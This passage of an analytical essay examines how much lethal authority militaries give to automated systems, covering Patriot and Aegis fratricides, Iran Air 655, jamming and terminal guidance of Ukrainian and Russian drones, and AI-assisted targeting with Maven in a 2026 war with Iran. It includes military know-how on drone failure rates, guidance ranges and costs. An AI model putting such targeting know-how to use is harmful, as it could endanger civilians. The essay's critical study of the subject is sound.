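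This is strong evidence that a military will take lethal authority back from a machine, even when doing so greatly reduces readiness. The reversal was more likely because the victims were allied and American airmen, and because the Air Force, which controlled permission to fire, had its own pilots flying within Patriot's range. It is much less certain that the military would have reversed course so quickly if the same errors had killed foreign civilians.

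The more fundamental fixes took longer. The Army changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the software's labels. Scharre wrote that the Army had corrected the problems. A year later, Hawley was less satisfied because training was not much longer, operators still changed jobs before they became expert, and similar errors still turned up in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

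Scharre uses these cases to make a qualified defense of human control. People failed to prevent either shootdown, but they could halt the system afterward. A Patriot that nobody could stop might have kept misidentifying aircraft and firing until it ran out of missiles. The argument is sound, but it only shows that a human can limit how long a failure lasts, which is a smaller role than most people have in mind when they ask for a human decision.

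### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the new Aegis system, but people made the decision to shoot.

The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and Iranian fighters used. The airliner was 27 minutes behind schedule, flew toward the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. A sailor picked up an IFF signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The signal probably came from a different plane, because the operator had aimed the IFF equipment at the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the target. When the captain learned of the possible threat, he had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

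Then a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was actually climbing. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first such report, the captain decided to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, and investigators could not explain why.

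Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reviewed the inquiry and decided that the captain had acted reasonably, that the errors had probably not changed the outcome, and that Iran bore the main responsibility. Crowe was hardly detached, since he had earlier told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, and the inquiry contradicted him on both points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

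Aegis had the correct altitude and the crew did not, but Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have done the same thing. If so, the captain was following something close to a rule that he should fire at an unidentified aircraft that comes from a military airfield, keeps approaching and ignores warnings. Software that had the correct altitude and followed the same rule might well have killed the same passengers. A better rule, which either a person or a program could have applied, would have given more weight to the climb, the civilian air corridor and the chance that the aircraft was an airliner.

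Earlier events had also pushed the rules toward firing. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark failed to fire on an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave commanders revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The Air Force, by contrast, made it harder to fire after mistaken shots in 2003. Much of what looks like a settled military attitude to lethal authority may simply reflect whether the last mistake was firing or failing to fire.

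Air defenses seldom target civilian aircraft, but Iran Air 655 is one of several cases. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defense, also examines Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, shot down in 2014, and a Ukrainian airliner shot down in January 2020. The condition that makes automatic fire tolerable for a ship at sea can disappear when a long-range missile battery operates near an airport.

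### Planned strikes

Time pressure does little to justify autonomy in a planned attack on a fixed target. A bridge or an airfield will still be there in an hour. If staff need a day to check for civilians nearby, they usually lose little by taking it, so there is almost always time for a human to decide. A commander may want to strike many targets quickly, and software can produce long target lists fast, but the commander chooses that pace and is not forced into it by an incoming weapon.

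Mobile targets are an intermediate case. A truck that launches missiles may stop for only a few minutes, and a strike that arrives after it has moved is wasted. A commander can still decide in advance that such a truck is worth attacking and have someone confirm what it is when it appears. The time limit is also less strict than the ship's, because a launcher that escapes may fire later, but its escape doesn't by itself kill the crew that hesitated.

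An attacker's claim that there is no time for a human decision deserves particular scrutiny because the attacker often controls the timing. Leys notes that autonomy is both a cause and an effect of faster warfare, so one side may have to act quickly because of the other side's machines. Physics limits the time available to the ship in the earlier example, but an army that shortens its own planning process and then finds people too slow has a much weaker argument for letting machines decide.

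### Drones in large numbers

The 2026 war with Iran has made mass attacks routine. The Conway Daily Sun reported that Iran launched missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf states daily. Cheap rockets and even cheaper drones have forced the United States and others to develop new defenses alongside the Patriot system.

Most attack drones are slow, so the difficulty is their number. A ship's radar could see a drone flying at 50 meters per second and a height of 100 meters from about 60 kilometers away, roughly 20 minutes before it arrives. A team that needs 15 seconds for each drone could deal with about 70 in that time. An attack by 100 would overwhelm the team, but a second team could handle the rest, as could software that sorts the radar tracks and leaves the decision to people. Time is much shorter when small drones appear at close range. One first seen 2 kilometers away and flying at 40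 meters per second arrives in 50 seconds, and three or four arriving together would take up all the time a team has.

Despite the criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts that defending against large missile attacks requires a high level of automation, and warns that crews who trust it too little can be overwhelmed. The same reasoning applies to drones. Mistakenly shooting down a friendly drone is also a small loss, which makes automatic fire more attractive where only drones are flying.

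However, crewed aircraft are often in the same airspace. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group in Yemen. It fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first hit its target after the crew had ejected, and the second missed by one or two plane lengths. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile.

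A person made the decision, and it came after many of the same failures seen in Kuwait two decades earlier. The ship's IFF was not working properly, and the people on watch did not know it. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. A radar aircraft overhead, which can give a ship more time to respond, also had radar trouble. Commanders had responded to the attack by reassigning strike jets to hunt drones and missiles, which put more friendly aircraft in the air. The US Navy's summary also lists too little training together and a lack of "forceful backup", the readiness of a crew to challenge a bad decision.

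The chance to stop the attack was of little use. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but that the officer supervising the strike group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire neither responsible nor prudent, a much harsher verdict than Crowe's in 1988, and the Navy relieved the captain of command. It also found that the IFF problem affected other ships, and by December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Automatic mode would have taken the decision away from Gettysburg's confused captain, but the software would have received the same faulty identification, and software on other ships would have received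 similar errors.

### Air combat

Seconds can also decide fights between aircraft. Leys describes a proposal for uncrewed aircraft that would escort bombers, and a Japanese plan for robotic aircraft that would help crewed fighters under a pilot's command. An escort that had to wait for permission to shoot down an incoming missile could not protect the bomber well. The case for automatic fire here is the same as for a ship under missile attack. Hunting enemy fighters is different, because the uncrewed aircraft can often choose whether and when to attack, and its target may have a pilot.

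Recent losses suggest that identification is at least as serious a limit as speed. Friendly fire destroyed three American F-15Es over Kuwait during the 2026 war, according to a Congressional Research Service count reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). On December 4, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (Scripps News, 2026). People shoot down friendly aircraft with ordinary weapons, so these losses are not in themselves evidence against autonomous ones. But they show that a modern air force with strong reasons to avoid such mistakes still makes them, in the kind of crowded sky where an autonomous fighter would have to choose its targets.

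## When the link to the operator is cut

Communication denial is the loss of the link between a weapon and its operator. It can result from jamming, distance, terrain, water or deliberate radio silence. A drone pilot who loses the radio link may have plenty of time to decide, but can no longer see the camera picture or control the drone, even to break off the attack. The crew of a ship under missile attack, by contrast, may have only seconds to decide but can still see the radar picture and switch its weapons off. In the earlier model, communication denial lowers q, the chance that a human decision arrives in time, and a complete loss of the link reduces q to zero.

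### What a weapon can do without its operator

Most drones depend on the operator to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. CSIS writes that without the link, most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course. An army that wants to avoid this has to decide before launch what the weapon will do when the signal stops.

The weapon can abort, which wastes the sortie but leaves the decision with people. It can continue toward a target the pilot has already chosen, using terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. Or it can search for a target that no human has seen.

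| After the link fails | Last human decision | What people can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | To send the weapon | Carry out the attack |
| Continue | To attack a particular target | Call the attack off |
| Search | To attack a type of target in an area | Check what the weapon has found, or call the attack off |

Terminal guidance leaves a weapon semi-autonomous, so an army can use it to counter much of the jamming it faces without giving a machine the authority to kill. This works only if the link lasts until the pilot has seen the target.

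The boundary can blur in flight. If the chosen truck passes behind some trees and the software picks up a similar truck on the other side, the software has selected a new target, whatever the official category. This risk grows with the distance at which the pilot hands over control. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that software in Ukraine used to recognize targets from 300 meters and later did so from an average of 1 kilometer in combat, and from 2 kilometers in the best conditions. At an assumed 20 meters per second, a drone takes 15 seconds to reach a target 300 meters away and 100 seconds to reach one 2 kilometers away. In 100 seconds, a truck's crew can get out and surrender. But a pilot who can choose a target from farther away is more likely to do so before the jamming starts.

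### How many drones jamming stops

The most useful count comes from one soldier, Jajcay (2025), whose *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* describes six months as a foreign volunteer on a Ukrainian attack-drone team. The team flew first-person view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target while watching the camera's view through goggles. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of sorties. Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning caused about 3 percent of sorties to fail, and interference from other drones caused at least another 3 percent to fail. In 43 percent of sorties, the drone hit the right target and exploded.

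One team's record cannot represent the whole front, and Jajcay served in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting. The losses also depended on orders, because commanders sometimes insisted on flying where enemy jammers were almost certainly running. The 43 percent success rate excludes missions that the team declined because of interference, weather or technical faults. If those count as failures, the rate drops to between 20 and 30 percent.

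Radio trouble was the largest cause of failure but not the only one. If the 37 percent of sorties lost to jamming and interference had gone as well as the others, the hit rate would have been about 68 percent. Some drones would still have crashed into trees and power lines. In about a tenth of all sorties, the drone reached the target but its warhead did not go off.

A much higher figure, that 90 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones fail, comes from a weaker source. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* took it from the Russian newspaper Izvestia, which got it from a Russian counter-drone unit near Bakhmut. The unit was describing its own success, and troops under attack can't easily tell a jammed drone from a faulty one. Even that report attributed the failures to distance and terrain as well as jamming.

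Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives a similar figure for a different kind of weapon, summarizing work on long-range strikes by RUSI, a British defense think tank. Those drones have to get past missiles and guns as well as jammers, and the jamming affects satellite navigation more than any link to a pilot. Neither figure is evidence for the other, although both amount to one drone in ten getting through.

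### Whether terminal guidance works

The most often repeated figure is a rise in the success rate of attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It comes from the CSIS report on Ukraine's capabilities, which Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, published in March 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) and Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* both quote that report, so the three amount to one source.

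The numbers are approximate and not quite consistent. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which is right for a rise from 20 percent, but a rise from 10 percent would be seven- or eightfold. It also concedes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Jajcay counted only hits on the intended target in which the charge exploded. By that stricter standard, the team started at 43 percent, and faulty warheads would have limited it to about 81 percent even if every drone had reached its target. Guidance software could therefore, at most, have nearly doubled the team's hits.

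The CSIS figure also does not isolate the effect of jamming. CSIS attributes the improvement both to resisting electronic warfare and to making up for pilots' lack of skill, so part of the gain would remain without jamming. Euromaidan Press reported that the new drones needed only 30 minutes of training, whereas Jajcay writes that a highly proficient FPV pilot can take months to train.

Ukraine has since run a more formal test. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial of seven companies' products, announced in September 2026 and run with Brave1, the government's defense-technology cluster. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometers, detect a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away, and hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in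 three attempts, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

That is a low bar, since a product that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing. One that hits 80 percent of the time passes nine times out of ten. Six passes out of seven suggest that most of the products hit more often than they miss, but the trial can't confirm a rate of 70 or 80 percent. The ministry's description doesn't mention jamming or decoys. The ministry adds that successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during 2026, but that measures how widely units use the software, not how often it works.

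| Figure | Who produced it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 43% hit | Jajcay's own tally | One team's sorties with manually flown drones |
| 90% fail | A Russian counter-drone unit | Ukrainian FPV drones near Bakhmut |
| About 10% arrive | RUSI | Long-range drones facing air defenses |
| 10–20% rising to 70–80% | CSIS | Attacks that land close enough to the target |
| 6 of 7 products pass | Ukrainian ministry | At least two hits in three attempts in a trial |

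None of these numbers comes from a comparison of the same pilots against the same targets with and without the software. The case for terminal guidance is still good because Ukraine keeps paying for it. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, and the ministry wants the guidance software to spread as widely as possible. Both the ministry and the soldiers in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) insist that a human still decides to attack. But the ministry also uses the term "fully autonomous mode" for the last 500 meters, so its wording doesn't reliably show who selected the target.

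As jamming stops fewer drones, the defender has more reason to fool the software. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (roughly, "The development can no longer be stopped", 2026) covers both the declining value of jamming and the use of dummy targets. CSIS reported in 2025 that software could recognize some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but only if engineers kept supplying it with new data from the front. With terminal guidance, a person has at least looked at the target before the software takes over, a check that is missing when a drone searches alone.

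### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On June 10, 2026, New Scientist reported that such drones had already killed people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the deaths to two years earlier. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

Kokhanovskyy says the Ukrainian military sent ten quadcopters toward Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026) reports that the drones flew 3 to 5 kilometers in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets. Nobody could watch or intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used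 ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones flew in afterward to check the result, which was reported as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

People had chosen the area, and the software chose everything inside it. If the account is true, fully autonomous weapons attacked people. But its only source is Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes confirmation as unlikely. The reported timing is also questionable. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's big counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counterattack or misremembered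 the year.

Kokhanovskyy described the mission as a one-time test and said that the project had gone no further because of "existing limitations". He could have meant the rules. According to defense-industry sources, Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of attacks on people, and officials at the embassy event said that the government was discussing looser rules with companies. Earlier reports, from 2023, described Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles, not infantry, without human help, which is consistent with a rule that treats people differently from objects. It is unclear whether the ban was already in force at the time of the test. If it was, someone either made an exception or ignored it, and everyone involved would have had a reason to call the mission a test.

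The results may also have been disappointing. The ten drones hit at most three targets, assuming one drone per target, and Jajcay's team did better than that with ordinary pilots. But nobody has said how many Russians were in the area, and three targets would be a good result if the field was almost empty. An academic interviewed by New Scientist therefore went too far in concluding that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping people involved.

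Without video, the army would have had trouble telling whether a drone had found nothing, attacked a tree stump or broken down on the way. Commanders therefore had no record to review before giving the drones more freedom.

Jamming does not seem to have forced the decision either. According to Small Wars Journal, the drones cut their own communications link, and piloted drones later reached the same place. Conditions may have changed in between, but the test looks like a trial of what the software could do rather than a last resort after pilots had failed.

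The ban is the best-supported reason why the test was not repeated. It probably isn't the whole reason, since a country fighting for its survival would have been under great pressure to change the rule if the weapon had been decisive. In 2025, Bondar told GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not deployed in Ukraine, at least not yet, which is consistent with one secret test the year before.

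### A gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later, the New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone, a cheap model called the Molniya.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and that, near the end of the flight, its software was supposed to pick the final target by recognizing a kind of object it had been trained on, in this case propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone never reached the station because it failed to get around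 a building next door.

Investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have controlled them. About six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. They carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data was unencrypted, so the investigators could see stored images of the terrain, which a drone can use to hold its course, and code that they said listed the kinds of object to attack.

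The missing antennas are strong evidence that no pilot was steering, but they don't show who chose the target, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the drone's computer was its hardware and denied selling it in Russia, but such a module can be used for navigation alone. Bondar nevertheless called it "the best proof" that Russia is testing autonomous targeting, as quoted in *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026). The claim that software selected targets depends mainly on Ukrainian experts' interpretation of the code. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. That its software had already picked out a tank when it hit the wall is a further inference.

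Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely accurate, "fully autonomous" may be the wrong label. An operator who sends a drone to a particular gas station has arguably selected the target, leaving the software to choose which part of it to hit. On that reading, the drone was semi-autonomous under the American definitions, with unusually capable terminal guidance. But if the tanks count as separate targets, the drone was autonomous. Headlines such as *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) omit this distinction.

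People chose to attack a gas station in a city, which endangered civilians whether a pilot or software guided the drone. The software seems to have contributed to the deaths by flying poorly. A pilot with a working video feed might have noticed people sheltering nearby and turned away, or might have steered around the building and blown up the propane tanks, which could have killed more people.

Small Wars Journal warns that weapons with little or no data link leave few logs or videos, so violations are harder to verify and easier to deny. In Zaporizhzhia, the investigators had unexploded drones and unencrypted files to examine. An army could hide which targets its software had selected by encrypting those files and leaving no drones intact.

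Ukraine says that Russia has tested such drones on the city since May. Ukraine is also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov. No one has reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests. Meduza notes that until now, both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only to follow targets that an operator had already chosen.

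### Keeping the pilot connected

Both armies also counter jamming with fiber-optic drones, which unwind a thin glass thread that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Radio jamming has no effect on this link. The pilot can select the target, watch the approach and change course until impact, so human control lasts longer than with terminal guidance.

Jajcay, who had no personal experience with these drones, reports other pilots' complaints about them. The cable can snag or tangle, which makes the drone harder to fly, and some pilots resisted using it. A drone with 10 kilometers of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model of similar range, and Ukraine could not obtain enough of the cabled drones.

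By Jajcay's figures, a radio drone sortie cost about $500 and 43 percent of sorties hit, so each hit cost about $1,160. If a fiber-optic sortie cost $1,000 and avoided all the losses from jamming and interference but no others, its hit rate would be 68 percent and each hit would cost about $1,470. The cable would be cheaper per hit only if jamming and other problems pushed the radio drone's hit rate below about 34 percent. Guidance software that saved the same sorties would lower the cost per hit if it added less than about $290 to each drone. An army therefore has a financial reason to prefer software, but it could get most of the saving from software that follows a target the pilot has chosen.

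The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces are trying to expand production of fiber-optic drones, partly to intercept Ukrainian bomber drones that carry jammers. One Russian military blogger claimed a range of more than 30 kilometers for one model, while another complained that there were too few. Yet CSIS regards Russia as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that hold back the West, and names Russia's V2U drone as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy. If jamming forced militaries to let software select targets, Russia would have little reason to invest in drones that a human still controls by cable.

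Radio links have improved as well. A second drone hovering in between can relay the signal when a hill or tall building blocks it. Digital radios that hop between frequencies are harder to jam, though Jajcay still found them rare. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* describes drones from eight manufacturers that flew missions of up to 25 kilometers and attacked targets under various kinds of jamming. These measures all raise q, but an enemy can respond by using stronger jammers or shooting down the relay.

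An army can also send the drone a shorter distance, or not send it at all. Jajcay could not recall a single strike on a target beyond mortar range, and a mortar shell cost less than $100. Most of the team's missions were second strikes on targets another weapon had already hit. In many cases, then, the alternative to an autonomous drone was an ordinary weapon that a human had already aimed.

Militaries have reasons to automate that cables and better radios don't remove. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) lists two motives besides getting past electronic warfare: relying less on human operators and overcoming human limits in identifying targets. A fiber-optic drone still needs a pilot for every attack, so a unit that has run out of pilots can't use one.

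### Under water and over the horizon

None of these remedies works well under the sea. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio waves within a short distance, and the very low frequencies that reach submarines carry only brief messages. Sound travels farther but slowly, at about 1,500 meters per second. A signal from a weapon 30 kilometers away takes 20 seconds to reach the operator, the reply takes another 20, and anyone listening may hear both. Sound also carries far too little data over that distance for live video.

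Navies found a partial solution long before fiber-optic drones. Many submarine torpedoes trail a wire through which the crew can steer them. If the wire breaks, the torpedo continues using its own sonar. Whether it then follows the chosen ship or searches for any ship depends on how well its sonar can tell ships apart.

A sea mine has no link to an operator. The crew that lays it chooses the place, and a simple contact mine explodes against whatever hull touches it, possibly years later. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them, and anchored ones to become harmless if they break loose. The treaty allows for the loss of control but limits how long a mine can stay dangerous afterward, much as an expiry time does for a searching drone. Compliance is not guaranteed. In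 March 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Turkish navy had to disable mines that had drifted toward the Bosphorus.

Mines suit navies because ships can avoid a known minefield, and because a minefield can keep the enemy out without sinking anything. Later designs such as the Captor mine were more selective, which kept most civilian vessels safe, but they could still attack a friendly submarine that entered the mined area.

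Long range does not by itself require a weapon to select its own target. A cruise missile aimed at a factory may fly for hours without contact, but a human chose the factory before launch. If jammers block its satellite navigation, it needs another way to find its position, such as comparing the ground below with stored images. This makes its navigation autonomous but gives it no authority over what to attack. Writers who count every such system as an AI weapon overstate how often militaries let machines decide whom or what to attack.

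Moving targets are harder to hit when the link is cut. A missile that flies 450 kilometers at 900 kilometers per hour takes half an hour, and in that time a warship making 30 knots can travel nearly 28 kilometers in any direction. The ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometers, so without an update the missile must search. Halving the missile's flight distance cuts that area to a quarter, so commanders can shrink the search by firing from closer, at greater risk to themselves.

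In the 1980s, the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk that could search for a ship at the end of a long flight. It retired the missile in the 1990s without having fired it in combat. The missile was known to risk hitting a neutral ship in the large area it searched, but the Soviet fleet it was bought to counter was also no longer the same threat, so its retirement is uncertain evidence that the Navy was reluctant to let a missile choose its own target. Satellites and aircraft can now send a missile new information during its flight, provided the enemy has not disabled them.

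Sometimes the side using the weapon cuts the link itself. A submarine, a stealth aircraft or a hidden ground unit may keep radio silence because a transmission would reveal its position. A weapon that keeps its receiver on can still receive a recall signal without transmitting, although the commander can't be sure that the signal has arrived.

Armed forces have been willing to let munitions attack radars without a link to an operator. Israel's Harpy, which several countries bought from the 1990s onward, circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives on it without human confirmation. The method works without a link because a radar broadcasts a signal that the weapon can recognize, though the weapon may miss a radar that its crew has switched off. Few civilian objects emit similar signals. A weapon that looks for trucks or soldiers by their appearance is much more likely to mistake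 civilians for targets, and the decades of experience with radar-hunting munitions provide little evidence that this risk would be acceptably low.

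## When a human approves what the machine has chosen

An armed force can use software to find and rank possible targets while requiring a person to approve or reject each one before anyone fires. That person formally keeps the authority to kill, but may have only a minute or two to judge a target that the software chose, using information that the same software selected.

### Why armed forces like it

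The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because it feared falling behind China, as Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment. Early versions picked out vehicles and people in images and video. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the system can suggest targets and help staff decide how to hit them. It has also used large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to summarize documents.

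Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If those 50 people worked 80 hours each, the old method took four hours of labor per strike and the new one takes about 14 seconds. Sankar sells the software, and planning is only part of the work, but few commanders would turn down even a tenth of that gain in speed.

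Approval also keeps an officer's name on the order. If a strike goes wrong, investigators know whom to question, and the government can truthfully say that a human made the decision. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, no matter how the operator learned of the target, so it needs no senior review. An army can therefore hand much of the work of choosing targets to software without any general or minister formally deciding to do so.

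Maven is convenient for other reasons too. In Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, the Pentagon's AI chief said it replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. More than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, though presumably few of them approve strikes.

### Minutes per target

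American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, with help from Maven, as O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The time available to review each target is

t = 1,440 × r / (n × k)

where t is in minutes, r is the number of reviewers on duty at any moment, n is the number of targets in a day and k is the number of reviewers who must look at each target. The table uses 1,000 targets. The numbers of reviewers are assumptions, and nobody takes a break.

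| Reviewers on duty (assumed) | One reviewer per target | Two reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 10 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 20 | 28.8 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |

Spending an hour on each target would take 42 reviewers on duty around the clock, or 84 people in 12-hour shifts. A large military could staff that, but if one commander had to sign every order, that commander would have only 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. In a fictional scenario in The Cove, an Australian officer has 90 seconds to authorize a strike that an ally's software has recommended, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to give an opinion.

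Mistakes can grow faster than the number of strikes. Suppose 2 percent of proposed targets are wrong and ten reviewers are on duty around the clock. With 100 targets a day, they have 144 minutes for each and catch 90 percent of the errors, so 0.2 wrong targets a day get through. With 1,000 targets a day, they have 14.4 minutes for each and catch half the errors, so ten wrong targets get through. The number of targets has grown tenfold and the number of missed errors fiftyfold. The catch rates are invented, but missed errors will grow faster than targets whenever haste makes reviewers less careful.

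This arithmetic understates the review that strikes against fixed sites receive. Albergotti's sources said that US Central Command keeps a target list compiled over decades, which military lawyers can scrutinize. Reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Much of the judgment is therefore made before the war, and the last check only has to establish that nothing has changed. If the original entry is out of date, a brief last check may miss the error.

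Such a tempo also becomes less useful as a war goes on. Hitting many sites at once is valuable on the first day, before the enemy can disperse, but less so later, when most of the remaining targets are buildings. By July, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted".

### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media put it at 182. American officials have told several news organizations that the United States was involved.

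The school building had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall built sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated the two, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, and the school later had its own website. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019. The people who planned the strike never saw the note, because the systems involved did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized by The Decoder.

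Reports differ on the software's role in the strike. In March, people briefed on a preliminary inquiry told the New York Times that Central Command officers had built the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, and officials called it "human error", as Futurism relayed. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor cites press reports attributing the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

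Claude's role is just as unclear. The Decoder repeated earlier reports that the model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. An officer who receives a thousand points of interest during a bombing campaign may see little difference between them and suggested targets.

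Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Sankar described targeting as a process and rejected the idea that AI picks the targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final call. A human probably did, but these statements don't establish what that person knew or how long they had to decide.

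The Pentagon could answer those questions but has not. Its investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In a CNN report carried by KEYT, an official later blamed the delay on failures that went back years and needed further study. The findings were still unpublished on November 26.

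The competing explanations may all be partly right. If Maven recommended the site, it probably did so because people had left an old entry in a database. The recommendation would have made the entry look current, and a reviewer who believed that Maven combined everything the military knew would have had little reason to look for a missing note. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search turned up the school. That is a good argument for software that looks for reasons not to strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them". They have mostly bought tools that serve the "always" side of the always/never dilemma.

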